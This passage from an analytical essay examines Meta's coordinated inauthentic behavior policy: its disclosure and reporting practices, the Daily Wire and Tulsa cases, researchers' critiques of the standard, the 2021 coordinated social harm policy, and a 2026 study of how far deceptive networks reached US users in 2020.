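The 2017 French presidential election suggests what would have happened without regular disclosures by the platforms. An operation from Russia targeted the election with methods much like those used in the United States the year before. The platforms did not yet disclose such operations regularly, and François and douek found that none had ever published detailed information about this one. French researchers preparing for the 2022 election therefore had no concrete examples to study.

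Meta now also publishes threat indicators, the technical and behavioral traces of an operation, on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. In a network linked to the Social Design Agency, for example, Meta identified two web domains that posed as local news outlets for readers in the European Union and Ukraine. Another platform can search its own posts for links to such domains and find accounts that Meta can't see. Meta also gets information from others. The think tank GLOBSEC was the first to draw attention to a fictitious polling institute in Moldova, which Meta later tied to the Moscow organization ANO Dialog.

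### Reporting and outside scrutiny in 2026

Meta's reports have become less frequent. Facebook moved to monthly CIB reports in March 2020, and Meta later adopted quarterly threat reports that also covered other dangers. In August 2025 Meta announced a change of format, and the next report, in December, covered two quarters. Meta has since published reports in March and August 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put its other enforcement statistics on the same twice-yearly schedule. In its reporting under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta also described an operation it had disrupted in Poland and Belarus in late 2025.

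The longer interval matters most around elections. Meta removed the Russian network aimed at Hungary before the country's election in April 2026, but didn't publish a full description until August. The network had six accounts, four Pages and about 15,200 followers, and had spent around $1,400 on ads. Meta's list of threat disruptions, updated on May 14, has no separate announcement of the case. The list's most recent announcements of single operations are from 2024 and concern Iran and Moldova. If Meta still holds to Gleicher's 2019 commitment to announce foreign interference at the time of enforcement, the Hungarian case is hard to reconcile with it.

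A company can have good reasons to delay an announcement. Some operators want publicity, because a reputation for secretly controlling elections is useful to them. During the 2018 US midterms, the IRA published a manifesto telling Americans that their votes were worthless and that it would decide who won. A company might reasonably wait until the polls close to avoid amplifying such a boast, but that would hardly justify waiting until August.

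Meta's published error rate does little to help outsiders judge its CIB decisions. In its March 2026 summary, the company reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because that is a percentage of everything people posted, rather than of everything Meta removed, there could still have been hundreds of millions of mistaken removals. The figure also combines all kinds of moderation, so outsiders can't use it to work out how often Meta mistakes a sincere movement for a covert network.

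Independent analysts used to supply some of the information missing from company statistics, but several of their institutions have closed or lost access to data. Renée DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she describes how platforms and researchers divided the work. Platforms could see internet addresses, login patterns and device information. Researchers could follow an operation across several services, test the platform's claims about who was responsible, and examine whether anyone had paid attention.

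Researchers' work sometimes made a threat look much smaller. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterms. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, but about 84% of them had received no likes. If a company had announced only the number of tweets, the threat would have seemed much larger.

According to DiResta, this cooperation collapsed after congressional investigators and others portrayed it as a censorship conspiracy. X, formerly Twitter, largely stopped sharing information with other companies, and the Observatory shut down under political pressure. DiResta has a personal stake in this history, and most of her evidence concerns Twitter and X. Meta still publishes much more about each network than X did about a recent Chinese one. X said it had found about 200,000 suspected accounts, of which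 some 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, but it said little about what the rest had done or whether anyone had read the posts.

The loss also affects Meta's reports, because readers increasingly have to take the company's claims on trust. In August 2026 Meta reported that about 248,000 accounts followed at least one Instagram account in the commercial network from Israel. Because the network's operators also ran fake accounts to promote the main ones, the follower count may be a poor measure of its real audience. Meta also stated that its automated systems typically block ads from the Russian operation Doppelganger before anyone sees them. That may well be true, but an outside team would need Meta's data to confirm it.

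## The criticism that the standard is too narrow

Some critics object to what the rule leaves out, and better disclosure would not satisfy them. Until Meta changed its wording to "false identities", a domestic network counted as CIB only if fake accounts were central to it. People who hid their ties to one another, or to whoever paid them, could stay on the platform as long as they used their real accounts.

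### Real people behind misleading Pages

In October 2019 the US newsletter Popular Information looked into why the Daily Wire, Ben Shapiro's conservative website, did so well on Facebook. *Facebook allows prominent right-wing website to break the rules* described 14 large Pages, with over 8 million fans in total, that linked only to the Daily Wire. Nearly all of them posted the same articles at the same time with the same text, and none disclosed a connection to the site. "The Angry Patriot" described its author as "a frustrated American tired of the establishment". "Conservative News" listed a website that contained only a link back to the Page. In September the 14 Pages drew about 1.27 million likes, comments and shares, almost four times as many as BuzzFeed News's main Page.

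Facebook first told the newsletter that it would leave the Pages up and soon give users better tools for seeing who ran them. After the story spread, it announced that it had investigated and found "real pages run by real people in the U.S." that broke no rules. Popular Information's *Keeping it "real"* then traced two of the Pages, "Conservative News" and "The Right News", to Forward Publishing, the Daily Wire's parent company.

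Both findings could be true. If an employee of Forward Publishing ran "Conservative News" from an account in their own name, the account would be authentic, but readers would still be wrong about who was addressing them. This wasn't CIB because Gleicher's policy update, published earlier the same month, limited the domestic rule to campaigns centered on fake accounts. Yet he had also described the problem as deception about which organization was behind a campaign, and the Pages fit that description.

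Facebook's wider rule on inauthentic behavior at the time banned using Pages to mislead people about the "identity, purpose, or origin" of whatever they represented. That wording did not mention fake accounts, so Facebook could apparently have warned the Pages or lowered their ranking without calling them CIB. Facebook did not answer the newsletter's follow-up questions about why it took no action.

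Another case shows how much could depend on a single account. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Has Removed More Than A Dozen Big Conservative And Liberal Political Pages*, Facebook cited its rules against spam when it took down over a dozen partisan Pages with more than 30 million fans combined. The Pages had recently promoted links almost exclusively to LifeZette, a conservative site founded by Fox News host Laura Ingraham. They resembled the Daily Wire's promoters in most respects, but the same fake account administered all of them.

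Popular Information made a different comparison, to seven progressive Pages with 1.8 million fans that Facebook removed in October 2018. The Pages, including "The Resistance" and "Reasonable People Unite", belonged to an activist named Chris Metcalf. (Metcalf himself counted nine Pages and 2.25 million followers.) They were among 559 Pages removed that month for spam and CIB. In *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) said that many of the operators had used fake accounts, or several accounts with the same name, to spread clickbait and send readers to websites full of ads. They called coordination "the bedrock of fundraising campaigns and grassroots organizations" but said that legitimate groups, unlike these operators, were open about who they were.

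Metcalf told reporters that he had no clickbait blog and would gladly follow Facebook's terms "if I understood what they were", according to the South China Morning Post. He had briefly promoted his own website, but it was defunct by the time of the takedown, and his Pages linked to many sources. Facebook rejected his appeals. Its announcement described the removed Pages mostly as a group, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he had used fake or duplicate accounts. Facebook's decisions about him and the Daily Wire were consistent if he had, but otherwise it punished him for something it tolerated from a larger network a year later.

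An unnamed former employee gave Popular Information a political explanation, claiming that a senior policy executive protected right-wing websites. The LifeZette removal counts against a simple version of that theory, because a conservative site lost its promoters. The fake-account requirement explains both conservative cases without favoritism, but it doesn't explain why Facebook didn't use its wider rule.

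Facebook eventually acted against another group of Daily Wire promoters. In the summer of 2020, Popular Information's *Facebook admits Ben Shapiro is breaking its rules* reported that five large Pages belonging to an outlet called Mad World News all posted the same Daily Wire link at the same moment, ten or more times a day. The links carried tracking codes that let the Daily Wire, but not Mad World News, count the resulting visitors, which would make sense if the Daily Wire was paying for them. Facebook first said it had no proof of a financial relationship, then said it had found one, but did not share its evidence. It temporarily lowered Mad World News's ranking and warned the Daily Wire for having an undisclosed paid relationship between publishers. Facebook's rule against such relationships thus covered a kind of hidden coordination that the CIB rule did not, but the penalty was much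 lighter than removal.

### The Tulsa prank

In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok and fans of Korean pop music reserved tickets they did not intend to use for a Trump campaign rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They also organized on Twitter, Instagram and Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump's comeback rally?* (2020). Many of the early messages pointed out that the campaign had originally scheduled the rally for Juneteenth, which commemorates the end of slavery in the United States.

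When douek asked on Twitter whether this was CIB, Gleicher said it would not have met Facebook's definition because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or coordinated to mislead people on Facebook itself. The people they fooled were running a campaign outside Facebook.

In her Slate essay, douek doubted that any principle separated this prank from less charming ones. She asked what would happen if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory targeted a Biden rally, or if young Russians signed up for American protests against lockdowns. Gleicher's test treats the QAnon followers the same way as the teenagers, as a viewpoint-neutral rule should. Read literally, it also permits what the young Russians did if they used their own accounts, because Facebook defined foreign interference as a type of CIB. Many people who laughed at the Tulsa prank would probably find the Russian case harder to accept.

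### Campaigns that recruit sincere people

The teenagers knew what they were taking part in, but *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) is more concerned with people who help an influence operation without realizing it. It examines three cases, mainly using Twitter data, and finds that professional operators had less control in each successive one.

The IRA's American campaign was the most tightly run. It used more than 3,000 accounts, about half of them in English. About 300 of these posed as Black activists or white conservatives, and they received 85% of all retweets of the IRA's English-language posts, about 18.5 million. They did well by joining existing communities. The Black Lives Matter movement was about 18 months old when the IRA first tweeted about it. On the right, the IRA retweeted one influential member of a conservative network more than 1,140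 times.

In the campaign against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group in rebel-held parts of Syria, most of the core accounts seemed to belong to sincere activists. Accounts hostile to the group outnumbered supportive ones by about 40% and posted roughly three times as much. When someone praised the rescuers, an activist would quote the tweet and tag a list of allies, who then replied and retweeted together. Russian state media promoted friendly journalists and gave the activists material, but Starbird and colleagues found little evidence that any government directed the activists. They acknowledged that they could not see private messages and had great difficulty telling activists from impostors.

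The remaining case was the conspiracy theories that follow mass shootings and terrorist attacks. After the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, several Twitter users needed no prompting to start arguing over whether the attack had never happened or someone had staged it to frame the suspect. They settled on the second theory because it fit the emerging evidence better. Russian and Iranian outlets amplified such theories but did not set off each new round.

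Starbird and colleagues concluded that a rule against CIB would work poorly against campaigns that real people had taken up. Removing fake accounts stops the operators from posting, but the people they have persuaded carry on. In *Disinformation's spread*, a short essay for Nature, Starbird went further and suggested that "unwitting agents" might even be the majority of participants in an effective campaign. The term comes from Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who defected in 1968, when unwitting agents were usually journalists.

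The argument is persuasive about the limits of takedowns, but less so about what should replace them. Starbird and colleagues suggested that platforms might judge a campaign as a whole and act on posts according to the campaign's strategic intent, even if the people posting were sincere. They admitted that this could conflict with freedom of speech and with the needs of activists, including those from oppressed groups. An antiwar campaigner who honestly distrusted the White Helmets could have a post removed because the Russian government found it useful. Gleicher's rule leaves that post up, but it also leaves much of the campaign in place.

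### Replacing inauthenticity as the test

Other researchers object to the concept itself. *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom* (Hurcombe et al., 2025) argues that the term shifts responsibility to outsiders. The paper draws on Meta's public announcements, in which "inauthenticity" was central to how the company discussed disinformation. Meta seldom discussed hyperpartisan or verified accounts with large audiences in these announcements, or the role of Facebook Groups in spreading anti-vaccine and election-fraud material. In its regular enforcement reports, the company presented the problem as already under control.

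The Daily Wire case fits this criticism well. The Pages involved gained from an algorithm that, according to Popular Information, rewarded articles shared by several Pages at once, but Facebook investigated only whether the people behind the Pages were real. Still, a company's press releases are weak evidence of what its engineers do. Meta could have changed how it ranked posts without describing the change as a response to disinformation.

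Thiele and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, argue that CIB confuses inauthenticity with an intent to manipulate, since people can use false names innocently or manipulate others under their real names. They propose to study "coordinated social media manipulation", which they define by intent. To infer who is behind a campaign, they combine a catalogue of visible traces with a model of why a sponsor would commission it. They also distinguish eight types of campaign. Giglietto describes research in this field as moving from inauthenticity toward manipulation more generally.

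This definition suits scholars, who can publish an attribution while calling it uncertain, but a platform has to decide whether to delete someone's account. Intent is usually harder to establish than a false name, and a moderator judging it would have to decide which attempts at persuasion were illegitimate. Gleicher's standard was supposed to spare Meta from making such decisions.

Rogers and Righetti tested how far coordination alone could identify manipulation. They looked for Facebook Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted the same links within 60 seconds of one another. By July 2024 they had found 743 that had done so with at least 23 links. These formed 19 networks, which included news organizations, gambling advertisers, scammers and supporters of politicians in several countries. Only one network was an influence operation, a set of anonymous Czech Pages, and its members all shared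 everything, just as those in the media groups did. The timing of posts could not distinguish real newsrooms from fake ones. They had started from accounts that shared links Facebook's fact-checkers had rated as problematic, so the mix does not represent Facebook as a whole.

They also found Pages with grassroots-sounding names that were still promoting the Daily Wire without disclosing the link. They connected this to how Meta had narrowed its definition, particularly its growing emphasis on "adversarial" actors. That change may explain some of the networks they found, but Facebook had approved similar Daily Wire Pages in 2019, before it adopted the adversarial wording. The fake-account requirement was already enough to keep those Pages up.

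### The case for a narrow rule

Their results also support the company's defense that a wider rule would catch ordinary political campaigning. Animal rights groups email instructions to supporters, who then flood a company's Page with matching comments. Local newspapers under one owner post the same story within seconds. A ban on synchronized posting would affect both, and a ban on coordination with bad intentions would require Facebook to decide whose intentions were bad. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) still lists separating legitimate activism from manipulation among the main difficulties for detection. Facebook acknowledged in its 2021 review of influence operations that many deceptive efforts fell short of CIB, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

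But Facebook had options between acting only on fake accounts and acting on all coordination. It could have required Pages under common control to disclose it, much as it already required political advertisers to say who had paid. "Conservative News" could then have kept posting Daily Wire articles under the Daily Wire's name. Such a rule would not affect campaigns that coordinate openly, and it would not depend on anyone's opinion of the articles. It would burden small groups whose organizers have reasons to stay anonymous, so Facebook might have limited it to Pages with large audiences.

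### The 2021 policy on networks of real accounts

Facebook made a partial concession in September 2021. Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, announced measures against "coordinated social harm", meaning campaigns by mostly authentic users who organize to break Facebook's rules repeatedly and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that such a group could do far more harm than any single post. Facebook could now act against the core of the network by limiting its reach or disabling its accounts, Pages and Groups.

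The policy's first target was a network of about 150 accounts, Pages and Groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. Its members used their own and duplicate accounts to promote the theory that the government's restrictions were part of a plan to take away citizens' basic rights, and typically presented violence as the way to end the restrictions. Facebook had repeatedly removed posts from the network for health misinformation, hate speech and incitement. It then removed the network itself and blocked links to its websites but, as the German broadcaster DW also reported, did not ban all Querdenken content.

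David Agranovich, Facebook's director of threat disruption, said the company had to be careful to distinguish "people who organically come together to organize for social change" from harmful networks, according to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook boosts fight vs conspiracies, violent groups*. Even so, some German observers were uneasy about Facebook's removal of Querdenken pages. The political scientist Simon Hegelich called it a political intervention for which Germany might be a test case, according to TUM's *Simon Hegelich is discussing Facebook's take down of Querdenken pages*. Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removal had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own Community Standards.

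The new policy replaced the requirement for fake accounts with one about content. Facebook would treat a group of accounts as a network only if they had repeatedly broken its rules on speech. This made the policy less neutral than the CIB rule, and it still did not cover the cases that had prompted the criticism. The Daily Wire's promoters had hidden their connection to it, but Facebook had not accused them of incitement or hate speech, and the Tulsa teenagers had only reserved seats.

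Foreign operators can use the same gap. In 2025 Meta reported that Russian operations in Africa had used authentic operators. If a local writer praises Russian policy under their own name and conceals who is paying, there is no fake account to find, and the articles may not break any content rules. Meta could still act if other parts of the network used false identities. Otherwise, it would have to rely on evidence of the payment, which investigators can rarely see from activity on the platform.

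### How deceptive networks reached Americans in 2020

Starbird had argued that sincere people spread much of an operation's message. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, could measure this for Facebook because Meta gave them data on who had seen the posts. Earlier researchers mostly had to estimate exposure from figures such as follower counts.

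The study covered 49 networks that Meta had removed and that targeted Americans between June 26, 2020 and February 15, 2021. Thirteen were CIB networks. The other 36 were financially motivated and used fake accounts and political posts to attract clicks. Together they reached about 37 million adult US Facebook users, or 15% of those active in the period, and 3 million on Instagram. The CIB networks reached 15.3 million people on Facebook and the financial ones 27.7 million, with some overlap.

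Three networks accounted for nearly 80% of the people reached on Facebook. Only the network run by Rally Forge, the marketing firm behind the Turning Point campaign, was CIB. One of the financial networks, from Kosovo, used a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to copies of Fox News content. It reached more than 10 million people.

Most people who saw the three networks' posts saw them because someone outside the networks had reshared them. Rally Forge reached 1.3 million users directly but 13 million through reshares. Across all the networks, only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw a post reshared one. Some networks relied little on outsiders' reshares, including one that reached 2.2 million people directly.

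These figures support critics who say the CIB label directs attention to too few networks. Meta publicly described the CIB cases but often not the financial ones, so a reader of its regular reports could have missed two of the three largest networks. The figures also support Starbird's point about sincere participants, since a few fake accounts gained most of their audience from people who probably did not know where the posts came from.

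But the same evidence gives Meta a good reason to look for fake accounts. If a small network starts a chain of reshares that reaches 13 million people, removing it early could prevent most of that exposure without punishing anyone who reshared in good faith. Removing Rally Forge after its posts had spread, however, could not undo the views they had received.

The study can't settle whether the rule should cover more networks of real people. Meta chose the networks, all of which it had removed for inauthentic behavior, and a campaign like the Daily Wire's would not have been among them. Meta also decided which accounts belonged to a network and which were outsiders, and told the researchers little about how it did so. If it mistook some paid participants for ordinary users, the study would overstate the share of exposure that came from outsiders.

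Reach is also a limited measure of harm. A post counted as viewed if it was visible for more than a quarter of a second. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues looked for effects on political knowledge, trust in the election and partisan news reading, but could not determine from their data whether the networks had caused any change.

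Appel and colleagues also had data from experiments that altered some users' feeds. People whose feeds contained no reshares, or showed posts in chronological order, saw less from the deceptive networks. This partly supports Hurcombe's argument that the platform's design matters as well as the conduct of outsiders. However, those people also used Facebook less overall, and too few of them had encountered the networks for the researchers to tell whether the new feeds reduced deceptive posts more than other posts.
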